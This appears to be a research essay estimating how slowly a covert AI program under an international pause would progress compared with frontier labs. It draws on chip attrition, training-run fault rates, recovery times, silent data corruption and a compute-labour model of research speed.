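Frontier labs would pull further ahead even if none of the covert program's chips broke, because they buy newer ones every year. Chip designs usually drop out of frontier training after about four years. Epoch AI finds a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that have already dropped out. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. If this pattern holds, a chip released in 2028 would train its last frontier model in about 2032, twelve years before the covert program reaches superintelligence in the scenario.

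The growth of the labs' stock matters far more to the gap than breakdowns do. If the world's stock grows by a factor $g$ each year and the covert program loses a share $a$ of its own, a gap of $G_0$ becomes

$$G_t = G_0\left(\frac{g}{1-a}\right)^t$$

AI 2027 forecast 2.25-fold annual growth up to the end of 2027. If that pace continued, a gap of 200 to one would widen in five years to about 11,500 to one even if none of the program's chips failed. With 9 percent attrition a year it would reach about 18,500 to one, and with 15 percent about 26,000 to one. Five years of losses at 15 percent would widen the gap as much as one year of growth in everyone else's chips. At 3 percent, they would widen it as much as about two months of that growth.

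Growth that fast may not last, and a wider gap doesn't slow the covert program's own work. If its 500,000 chips can train a certain model in 100 days in 2029, they can do the same in 2034 as long as they all still work. But if breakdowns disabled 9 percent of the remaining chips each year, the same training run would take about 160 days in 2034. At 15 percent a year, it would take about 225 days.

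## Failed experiments and restarted training runs

A chip that breaks permanently during a large training run reduces the program's stock by one and also stops thousands of healthy chips. A loose cable or a programming mistake can stop them too. These interruptions reduce $t$, the time the run spends making progress, in the formula for the size of a training run. A covert program might have no more than twice as many faults per chip as a frontier lab, but its engineers would probably take much longer to recover from each one, which could waste more training time than the additional faults.

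### Why one fault stops every chip

The chips in a large training run combine their corrections to the model after every step, so if one stops responding, the others can't finish the update. They wait until the software times out, and then the whole run stops.

Engineers limit the damage by regularly saving checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which it can restart. After a fault, they find the faulty server, replace it with a spare, reconnect the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. A fault on the fiftieth day therefore delays the run by the time since the last checkpoint plus the time needed to restart, instead of by fifty days.

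### How often runs stop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known record of such faults. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, and in 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions and 47 planned ones for tasks such as software updates. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, most of them in the chips or their memory.

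The run therefore stopped unexpectedly once every 3.1 hours. Multiplied by the number of chips, that is one interruption for every 50,700 chip-hours, so a single chip would work for almost six years between interruptions. If faults strike at random, the chance that at least one interrupts a job on $n$ chips lasting $h$ hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-nh/50{,}700}$$

An experiment that runs for 24 hours has about a 3 percent chance of interruption on 64 chips and a 38 percent chance on 1,024. If faults were twice as common, the chances would be 6 and 62 percent. An interrupted experiment can continue from its last checkpoint, but only after a person or a program detects that it has stopped.

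### What each stop costs

Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely wastes more work after each fault. If a save takes time $\delta$ and faults come every $M$ on average, the best interval between saves is roughly

$$T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

By the Young–Daly rule, the best interval between saves in the Llama 3 run would have been about 19 minutes if each save had taken one minute.

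Saving takes up a share $\delta/T$ of the running time. A fault strikes on average halfway between two saves, so repeated work takes up another $T/2M$. If each recovery takes time $R$, the share of total time that advances the training is about

$$U = \frac{M}{M+R}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{T} - \frac{T}{2M}\right)$$

The table applies this to runs of different sizes, using Llama 3's fault rate, one-minute saves and the best interval in each case.

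| Chips in the run | Ten-minute recovery | Same, with twice the faults | One-hour recovery | Same, with twice the faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 97% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| 4,096 | 94% | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| 16,384 | 85% | 77% | 68% | 52% |
| 50,000 | 70% | 56% | 41% | 25% |

In a run the size of Llama 3's, taking an hour to recover from each fault reduces useful training time more than doubling the number of faults does. Cutting recovery from an hour to ten minutes would raise useful time from 68 to 85 percent, while preventing half of the faults would raise it to 80 percent. Quick diagnosis and spare servers can therefore matter more than chip reliability.

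The losses also grow with the size of the run, because faults become more frequent and each one stops more chips. On 1,024 chips, a slow team with unreliable hardware loses only a few percent more than a good team, but on 50,000 chips it gets about a third as much done.

Meta's Llama 3 run made progress more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent in the table, partly because engineers had shortened the saves and restarts. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work.

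### Fault rates in other clusters

Fault rates vary a lot even among experienced operators. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) studied 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, which together had 24,000 A100s and ran 4 million jobs. They measured 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on one cluster and 2.34 on the other, and suspect that heavier workloads were wearing on the first cluster's chips. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per thousand server-days in a newer Meta job on about 32,000 chips.

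Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller operation. Lablup, a Korean software company, helped run a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s on which another Korean company, Upstage, trained its Solar Open model. The run used 480 of the chips and ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours of training, or once every 56 hours.

The table converts these rates to chip-hours, assuming eight chips per server.

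| Cluster or run | Chips | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 480 | 27,000 |
| Meta's general research cluster | 16,000 | 29,500 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 50,700 |
| Meta's vision research cluster | 8,000 | 82,000 |
| Meta's newer large job | 32,000 | 83,000 |

The comparison is rough, because operators count faults differently and Solar Open's operators chose to make some of its 23 stops. Still, the highest rate is three times the lowest, and all these clusters had normal access to Nvidia's support. A covert program with twice Llama 3's fault rate would be only slightly worse than Solar Open's cluster. Doubling is a reasonable guess for a program with older chips and hotter buildings, though nobody has measured one.

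The failure rate can also change quickly. On Meta's general cluster, it varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per thousand server-days within a year. A bug in the software that controls the chips caused one period of high failure rates, which ended when engineers fixed the bug.

A few bad servers often cause a large share of the disruption. Kokolis and colleagues use the term "lemons" for servers that pass routine checks but keep failing. Lemons made up 1.2 percent of the general cluster but affected 13 percent of its daily jobs. After Meta began detecting and removing them, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more chips fell from 14 to 4 percent. Three of the Solar Open operators' 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which a server was absent from a large run, mostly because staff had deliberately kept it out.

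Finding machines that fail repeatedly takes a few weeks of records from many jobs, so a covert program could probably do it. It would be harder if each site kept its own records and staff weren't allowed to compare them.

### Diagnosis and spares

The Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has shown that a good operator can lose little training time to failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips making progress up to 97 percent of the time. Its monitors detect a lost chip in about 10 seconds, whereas standard software may wait 10 minutes. If they can't identify the faulty server, the system removes a whole group of suspect servers and checks them later. One such group had eight servers, although usually only one or two are faulty.

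ByteRobust keeps replacement servers on standby with their software already loaded. It keeps enough to cover 99 percent of the cases in which several servers fail at once, which is four for a job on 1,024 servers. It also saves checkpoints in the memory of other servers, so it can save after every step while slowing the run by less than 1 percent.

Most failures can be fixed without a complex diagnosis. In 19 large jobs, removing a server flagged by monitoring fixed about a third of the failures, trying again fixed 23 percent, and undoing a recent code change fixed 9 percent.

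A covert program could easily set aside four servers in a thousand as spares, but it would have to keep replacing the ones it used. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, where many failures needed repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers, a job on 1,024 of them would use up four spares in two to six days. After that, the run would depend on how fast the program's own technicians could repair the broken servers.

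Solar Open's operators had only three spares, and smaller jobs often occupied them. Automatic restarts resumed training after a median of 1.9 hours, though there were only four. When staff had to step in, the median was 3.3 hours and the longest stop lasted 53 hours, because some faults happened at night or at the weekend. Loading the checkpoint and data alone took 33 minutes on average. Once, the run couldn't restart for hours because nobody had renewed the chips' software licences after a repair.

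These delays did limited damage because a run on 480 chips goes a long time between stops. At the same rate of stops per chip, a run on 16,384 chips would stop about every 1.6 hours. If each stop lasted 3.3 hours, the chips would be idle two thirds of the time. An hour-long recovery is therefore not a pessimistic assumption for a team without ByteDance's tools.

The hardest faults can require outside help. When Solar Open's operators moved from tests on a few servers to the full 60, starting a run took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. Five organisations, including Nvidia and the company that supplied the storage, had to combine their records to find the cause. The training software was overwhelming the storage system with small, scattered requests for data. After both sides changed their software, a run started in less than eight minutes. Kokolis and colleagues also thank Nvidia's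 engineers for helping Meta debug its research clusters. A covert program could hire people with the same skills, but a storage company's engineers would know their own system better, and strict compartments would keep the program's staff from seeing one another's records.

An inexperienced team can lose much of its training time to failures, as Meta once did. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of earlier runs, describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a model it released in 2022, on 992 A100s. Hardware and other problems stopped the run more than 40 times in two weeks, or about once every 8,000 chip-hours. Training that should have taken about 25 days took 57, so 44 percent of the time was useful. By 2024, Meta had raised that share to more than 90 percent while using sixteen times as many chips. A covert team might have an equally bad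 first run, but it could improve faster than Meta did because Meta and others have since published much of what they learned.

### Errors that don't stop the run

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. The cause is often a small defect that shows up only at a certain temperature or workload, or after years of wear. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the heavy load of AI training can bring out defects that the manufacturer's tests would probably have missed. Google estimated that it had a silent error every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions in Llama 3's training to such errors.

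Silent errors are hard to trace because chips constantly combine their results, so one wrong correction enters the shared update and spreads to every copy of the model. In Meta's newer job on 32,000 chips, silent errors and similar numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to only seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, and engineers identified the server responsible for that part of the model.

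Standard tests miss many of these servers. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of them. *SDCs in the Wild*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the industry's usual short tests also miss faulty chips, and that engineers often can't tell a hardware fault from a software one.

ByteDance looks for a bad server by repeating part of the real training job on small groups of servers. With 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23, the engineers first make six groups of neighbours, 0 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on, and each group trains a cut-down version of the model. If the group containing servers 12 to 15 fails, the engineers regroup all 24 by the remainder when each server's number is divided by six. If the group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19 then fails, the faulty server must be 13, the only one in both failing groups. Two rounds are enough if the error appears in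 both, but an intermittent fault may not appear each time.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much servers with silent errors harm training. A cloud provider lent the researchers 15 servers that had failed its checks for these errors. Each trained a model alongside a healthy server, with the same data and with software that made healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

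When the researchers trained models from scratch, the error on the faulty servers stayed almost identical to the error on the healthy one. But the models' parameters gradually drifted apart, which an engineer who watched only the error would have missed. The researchers then trained an existing model further on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and the differences were no greater than those from reshuffling the training data. On one server, the error spiked near the end of one task, and the model's accuracy fell from 91 percent to zero.

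A typical silent error seems to do little harm, which is mostly good news for a covert program. But the tests used short runs on single servers. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* describes further experiments on faulty hardware, in which the damage depended strongly on how stable the training already was. A run with an aggressive new method or an unusually large model would be more at risk than a routine one.

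### When a bad chip looks like a bad idea

A silent hardware error can waste more than one run's chip time if it leads researchers to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a team tests a new training method and the model's error shoots up. The method may be bad, but a faulty chip can have the same effect. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that many such problems come from the model's design, data or settings, and that hardware faults have received less attention.

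The cause of a crash can be just as unclear. In one month, 62 of ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 chips crashed because a program tried to use memory it shouldn't. Engineers traced 41 of these crashes to the researchers' code and 21 to the infrastructure, meaning the hardware or the software that the code ran on. Of the 26 jobs that froze, they traced 21 to infrastructure faults, so a team that always blamed its own code would often be wrong.

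The danger for experiments depends on how many ideas fail anyway. Let $b$ be the share of ideas that would ruin a run on healthy chips, and $e$ the chance that bad hardware ruins a run that would otherwise have gone well. The chance that hardware caused any particular failure is

$$\frac{e(1-b)}{b + e(1-b)}$$

If $b$ is 20 percent and $e$ is 1 percent, the answer is about 4 percent. A team that always blamed the idea would be right 96 percent of the time, so it would have little reason to question the habit. It would wrongly reject eight ideas in 1,000 experiments. If $e$ rose to 5 percent because nobody had removed the bad servers, it would wrongly reject 40.

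The harm builds up when researchers test the same idea at several sizes before using it in a large run. If each test has a 5 percent risk of wrongly rejecting a good idea, the idea has a 77 percent chance of surviving five tests, compared with 95 percent at a 1 percent risk. These rates are made up, but Meta's experience suggests how bad servers could cause such errors. With seven bad servers among about 4,000, an experiment on 64 randomly chosen chips would have a 1.4 percent chance of including at least one bad server, and an experiment on 1,024 chips would have a 20 percent chance. Most experiments that included a bad server would still give a sound result, because these servers make mistakes only some of the time.

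A simple test can often show whether faulty hardware caused a failure. *Silent data corruption*, an explanatory page, recommends returning to the last checkpoint and repeating the calculation. If the error shoots up again on different chips, the idea or the code is probably at fault; otherwise, the team should suspect the hardware. The test uses much less chip time than repeating the whole experiment, but the team has to think of it and have healthy chips available. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how staff at Adept, an American AI company, had to investigate strange errors in their large runs this way.

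A short-staffed program would be tempted to skip this work and move on to the next idea. Having AI run the experiments wouldn't necessarily help, since one of the models in TasteVal rarely repeated a run even to check whether a good result was luck. But the program could set up its software to run the repeat test automatically after every suspicious failure.

### What a covert program could avoid

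Hardware faults rarely disturb small experiments. In Meta's research clusters, faults affected only 0.2 percent of jobs, but those jobs were so large that they made up 18.7 percent of the running time. Most of Tülu 3's experiments used 32 chips or fewer and finished within a day. At Llama 3's fault rate, each of these would have had at most a 1.5 percent chance of interruption. A covert program could therefore do much of its research with few interruptions, even if repairs were slow.

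Runs on a few hundred chips are also manageable without a large staff. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes how a team trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips. The team had hardware problems almost every week, but frequent checkpoints and four spare servers kept the disruption small.

Post-training can also tolerate faults, because many chips work on separate attempts at a task and one can fail without spoiling the others' work. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes software that takes advantage of this. In a test on 128 chips with a deliberate fault every ten steps, restarts took less than 5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent under ByteRobust.

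The largest runs remain the most difficult, but labs have published solutions for those too. Salpekar and colleagues expect a fault every 18 minutes in a run on 100,000 chips. Restarting everything takes up to ten minutes, which would leave only 44 percent of the time for training. They instead divide the chips into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model, so that a failed chip stops only its own group.

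Once the group has recovered, it copies the latest version of the model directly from the other groups. They complete another step during the copying, so the returning group contributes a blank correction to that step and receives the same update as the others, which makes all the copies match again. In a test with 98,000 chips, this reduced the delay per fault from ten minutes to three and raised useful time to 80 percent. Tests on 256 chips suggested that the missing contributions did not significantly harm the finished model.

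A covert program could read these descriptions and build its own version. ByteRobust has about 40,000 lines of code, much of which an AI could now write. Getting the software to work would take longer, because some problems appear only at full scale, as Solar Open's storage fault did. The covert program would have to use part of its limited chip time to find them.

A mature covert program that uses published software and has plenty of spares might lose 10 to 20 percent of the time in its large runs, compared with the 3 to 5 percent Meta lost in its run on 32,000 chips. The covert program's first large runs could easily lose half their time.

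## How much the disadvantages slow progress when combined

A covert program's handicaps multiply, because each one reduces the progress that remains after the others. On middling assumptions, a program with one two-hundredth of the labs' research chips would work about 14 times more slowly than the labs because of chip numbers alone. Poor quality would slow it by a further factor of about 3.3, making it about 47 times slower overall. These figures come from a deliberately simple model with several guessed inputs, so they illustrate how the handicaps combine and are not a forecast.

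### A model with two inputs

The model treats research as the product of chips and people. Let $C$ be the program's usable research compute and $L$ its effective research labour, each as a fraction of what the frontier labs have. The program's pace, as a fraction of theirs, is

$$P = C^{a} \times L^{1-a}$$

The exponent $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much chips matter. If it is 0.5, chips and labour matter equally, and a program with a quarter of the labs' compute but the same labour progresses at half their pace.

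With 500,000 H100e against the labs' 100 million, and equal labour, the pace is

$$\left(\frac{1}{200}\right)^{0.5} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percent of the frontier. Two hundred times fewer chips slow the program only 14 times, because its researchers can partly make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully.

The quality handicaps then reduce both inputs.

| Input | Program relative to a frontier lab | Basis |
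|---|---|---|
| Useful time in training runs | 0.61 | Twice the faults and hour-long recoveries, against ten-minute recoveries at a lab |
| Chips still working after five years | 0.62 | Attrition of 9% a year |
| Speed of the data centres | 0.8 | Guess, assuming slower networks and worse cooling |
| Effective research labour | 0.3 | Guess, assuming a small team with little frontier experience |

Usable compute falls to

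$$C = \frac{1}{200} \times 0.61 \times 0.62 \times 0.8 \approx 0.0015$$

and the pace to

$$P = 0.0015^{0.5} \times 0.3^{0.5} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 percent. At that rate the program needs 47 years for the work the labs do in one.

The calculation understates the program's relative pace by applying the useful-time figure to all its compute, even though interruptions hardly affect small experiments. If the figure applied to only half the compute, the relative pace would be 2.4 percent. However, the calculation also favours the program by comparing it with the labs of 2029. If the labs' compute grew a hundredfold by 2033, as it does in Plan A, the program's relative pace would fall by another factor of ten, though its own research would not slow down.

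### How much research depends on chips

Published models of AI research disagree widely about $a$. The lowest value, 0.3, comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which covers technology in general. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of research and development spending in American data, and leaves 0.3 for everything physical. A value of 0.3 is probably too low for AI research, which needs far more expensive equipment than most fields.

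Two recent analyses of Anthropic give compute a weight near the middle of the range. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes for simplicity that compute for experiments and labour are similarly important. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives compute a weight of 0.45.

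The AI Futures Project thinks chips matter more. Its best guess in *Plan A*, the post on further research, is that ten times less compute would make the final stretch to superintelligence six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The exponent that turns a factor of 10 into a factor of 6 is

$$a = \log_{10} 6 \approx 0.78$$

and the range runs from 0.54 to 0.90. Forethought quotes the same team as saying that each tenfold increase in compute speeds things up about five times, which gives 0.70.

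| Source of the exponent | $a$ | Slowdown from a 200-to-one chip gap alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.30 | 5 times |
| Tadepalli | 0.45 | 11 times |
| Cotra | 0.50 | 14 times |
| Forethought, quoting the AI Futures Project | 0.70 | 41 times |
| AI Futures Project's best guess | 0.78 | 62 times |

The two exponents differ partly because they measure different things. Cotra's applies to a lab that loses chips but keeps its researchers. The AI Futures Project's applies to a period when AI does the research, so a lab that loses chips also loses research labour. The AI Futures Project's exponent should therefore be higher, even if both parties agreed about the value of an experiment. Applying 0.78 and then reducing labour separately, as the simple model would, partly counts the same loss twice.

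The team says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is currently improving. Its estimate also covers only a tenfold change in compute, so applying it to a 200-fold change assumes that each further tenfold cut has the same effect.

### When people can't replace experiments

The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for some missing compute. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. The more general version of the model is

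$$P = \left(a\,C^{\rho} + (1-a)\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

It turns into the simple formula as $\sigma$ approaches 1. If $\sigma$ is well above 1, talented researchers can substitute for experiments fairly easily. If it is near zero, the scarcer input limits progress, and adding more of the other doesn't help.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the labs responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate for $\sigma$ of 2.58.

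Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. Each operation has become cheaper, but models have grown so much that an experiment close to the size of the best model now costs more than it used to, even relative to wages. With this measure, the estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that people can't replace experiments at all.

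A covert program's estimated pace depends heavily on which of these versions is used. With the compute and labour from the worked case, weighted equally, $\sigma$ = 2.58 gives about 10 percent of the frontier pace, while a value near zero gives 0.15 percent.

The data can't settle the question, because there are only 27 observations, one per lab per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio was wrong but constant, the estimates would change little. But they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time, because their assumption fixes the number of large experiments a lab can run.

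The 0.15 percent in the bleak version also suggests a greater slowdown than a covert program would face, because that version counts experiments relative to a lab's own largest model. A program that kept its models small could run as many of these experiments as anyone, though it would learn only what works on small models. The 10 percent figure assumes researchers can plan around a shortage of hundreds to one, which is far outside the range of the data.

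Other researchers have avoided the problem. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly to keep the model simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models how AI takes over human research tasks. It notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress, and leaves that to later work. An exponent of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has good evidence for it.

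### Which inputs matter most

In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others keep their values from the worked case, where the pace is 2.1 percent.

| Input | Range | Pace relative to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent $a$ | 0.78 to 0.3 | 0.5% to 6.1% |
| Labs' research chips per covert chip | 500 to 36 | 1.3% to 5.0% |
| Effective research labour | 0.1 to 1 | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Useful time | 0.36 to 0.9 | 1.6% to 2.6% |
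| Speed of the data centres | 0.5 to 1 | 1.7% to 2.4% |
| Chips still working after five years | 0.44 to 0.86 | 1.8% to 2.5% |

Varying the exponent across its range changes the estimated pace by a factor of about 13, far more than anything else. The number of chips and the quality of the staff each change it by a factor of three or four, while useful time, data centres and attrition each change it by a factor of 1.6 at most. An intelligence agency assessing how dangerous a covert program is would therefore learn more from a good count of its chips than from inspecting its cooling.

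The program would progress at about 15 percent of the frontier labs' pace if every input except the exponent were at its most favourable, and at 0.4 percent if everything were at its least favourable. Neither extreme is likely, but a treaty that is safe against a program at 2 percent might not be safe against one at 15 percent.

The exponent $a$, which sets how much compute matters relative to labour, hardly affects the quality correction. In the worked case, poor quality cuts compute to about 0.3 of what the chip count suggests, and labour is also 0.3. Since $0.3^{a} \times 0.3^{1-a}$ is 0.3 for any $a$, the correction stays at about 3.3. The dispute over $a$ is therefore almost entirely about how much the number of chips matters. If $a$ is 0.3, the chip shortfall slows progress by a factor of 5, so quality accounts for a large part of the total slowdown. If $a$ is 0.78, the chip shortfall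 slows progress by a factor of 62, and quality accounts for a much smaller part.

### Handicaps that make each other worse

The inputs aren't fully independent. Weak staff lower $L$, but they also take longer to find a broken server, which lowers useful time and hence $C$. If the program doubled its effective labour from 0.3 to 0.6 by taking over an experienced team, its pace in the model would rise by 41 percent. If that team also cut recovery from an hour to ten minutes, useful time would rise from 0.61 to about 0.91 of a frontier lab's, even with twice as many faults, and the total increase in pace would be 73 percent. The table therefore understates both the value of good engineers and the harm done by compartments that stop them from comparing records.

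Poor cooling both slows data centres and makes hardware fail more often, so a program with the slowest data centres will probably also have the highest hardware attrition. The worst values in the estimated ranges tend to occur together.

A few interactions between the disadvantages help the program. As its stock of chips shrinks, its largest runs get smaller, and smaller runs stop less often. A small stock also needs fewer people to direct it, so a staff shortage may hurt less than the 0.3 implies. And the program can choose work that its weaknesses affect less, such as small experiments and post-training, whereas the model assumes it does the same mix of work as a lab.

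### Ten years for one year's work

In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader of Plan A found its covert branch baffling. The pause begins in early 2030, and the reader put superintelligence in an unrestrained race at 2031, so the covert program starts about a year's work from superintelligence but doesn't reach it until 2044. The reader asked why one year's work should take the program more than ten, especially when the labs would meanwhile publish virtually all their algorithms. The reader also doubted that China would accept a pause that left its models a year behind the American ones. If China got parity as part of the deal, the program would have only the final part of the work left to do.

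One of the scenario's authors answered that a year of racing means a year of work with vastly more chips, and that the rest depends on how much algorithmic progress leaks.

The reply is right that calendar time is a poor measure of work. In the model, with $a$ = 0.5 and no quality handicaps, the secret program would take 14 years to do one year of frontier research. This matches the interval from 2030 to 2044, partly by luck. With the AI Futures Project's own exponent, the same chip gap would mean 62 years, before any help from leaks.

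The gap of 200 to one may also be the wrong comparison for a race, in which labs keep their methods secret and the leader depends mostly on its own chips. Against one of five equal labs, the gap is 40 to one. Based on chip numbers alone, a year of that lab's progress would take the program about 6 years at $a$ = 0.5 or 18 at $a$ = 0.78. Including the quality handicaps raises these figures to about 21 and 59 years. The reply therefore still holds, but the size of the slowdown depends heavily on which rival the program is compared with.

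It might seem that AI must break this arithmetic, because research speeds up as AI improves and the last part of the journey goes fastest. But the acceleration applies to both sides. Let $A$ be the level of AI and $f(A)$ the rate at which an unrestrained lab would improve it from that level. If the covert program always goes at a fraction $P$ of that rate, the time it needs is

$$T = \int \frac{dA}{P\,f(A)} = \frac{1}{P}\int \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

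which is $1/P$ times as long as the lab needs, however sharply $f(A)$ rises. A program at 7 percent of the pace takes 14 times as long over the easy part and 14 times as long over the explosive part.

### Leaks and dying chips

A program doesn't have to do all the work itself, and its pace won't stay constant. Suppose it loses a share $q$ of its chips each year. The amount of work it completes in $T$ years, measured in years of frontier research, is

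$$W = \frac{P_0}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kT}\right), \qquad k = -a\ln(1-q)$$

where $P_0$ is its pace at the start, before any chips have failed. In the worked case that is 2.7 percent.

At 9 percent attrition, $W$ never reaches 1. The program's chips would fail before they could finish the work, so it would complete only about 0.57 of a year's frontier progress, however long it ran. To complete the full year, it would have to borrow at least 43 percent of the progress or work faster.

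The next table shows how many years the program needs to match one year of frontier progress, depending on how much of that progress it can borrow. The 38 percent figure is Plan A's guess at the share of progress that covert programs could use if labs published nearly everything, and the 67 percent figure is its guess for algorithms and data alone.

| Share of progress borrowed | Chip numbers alone | All handicaps, 3% attrition | All handicaps, 9% attrition |
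|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 years | 54 years | Never |
| 38% | 9 years | 28 years | Never |
| 67% | 5 years | 13 years | 18 years |

Leaks can therefore shorten the program by decades, more than better cooling or faster repairs could. For the program to finish in fourteen years with every handicap and 9 percent attrition, leaks would have to supply about 72 percent of what it needs. If the scenario's date of 2044 is about right, either a lot leaks or the program is much better run than the worked case assumes.

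The table is too favourable to the program in one respect, because it treats the borrowed progress as available from the start. The open projects have to make a discovery before anyone can copy it. In Plan A, those projects pause when their AI reaches the level of top human experts, so for several years there is little new to copy about the final step. A covert program that had copied everything up to that point would have to do the rest on its own chips, at its own pace.

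### When AI does the research

AI researchers would remove the program's worst staffing problems. If they raised its labour to the frontier level, the program's pace in the worked case would rise from 2.1 to 3.9 percent of the frontier pace, and it would need 26 years instead of 47 to match one year of frontier progress.

But AI researchers run on chips, and the labs have more of those. Suppose AI does all the research on both sides and each side divides its chips in the same way between running AI researchers and running their experiments. The program then has one two-hundredth of the labs' compute and one two-hundredth of their labour. Whatever $a$ is, the formula gives

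$$P = \left(\frac{1}{200}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{1}{200}\right)^{1-a} = \frac{1}{200}$$

so the chip gap counts in full. This is probably too pessimistic, because a thousand AI researchers working in parallel don't achieve a thousand times as much as one. They duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. If doubling both inputs less than doubles progress, a smaller team loses less than its size suggests, and the AI Futures Project's sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut would fit this well.

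Running the AI may also take less compute than the experiments. AI 2027's compute forecast, from April 2025, projected that the leading lab would use only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments. A covert program could use a larger share to run the researchers, but it would then have fewer chips for testing their ideas.

The greater danger is a feedback loop in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement through software alone. Whitfill and Wu worked out when a loop of that kind becomes explosive. If the simple formula holds, the condition is

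$$\phi + (1-a)\lambda > 1$$

Here $\phi$ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, with values below 1 meaning harder. $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. With made-up values of $\phi$ = 0.5 and $\lambda$ = 0.8, the left side is 1.06 if $a$ is 0.3, and the loop leads to an explosion. If $a$ is 0.5, the left side is 0.9, and progress falls further and further behind an explosion.

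The condition doesn't depend on the number of chips, so if a loop is possible for a lab with 20 million H100e, it is also possible for a covert program with half a million, though it would build up much more slowly. But if people and experiments can't easily replace each other, the condition becomes $\phi > 1$, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

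### Could a covert program copy Anthropic's acceleration?

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up a lab comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

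METR's public case relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

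Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The analysis of bottlenecks matters most for a covert program. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this analysis was among the redactions.

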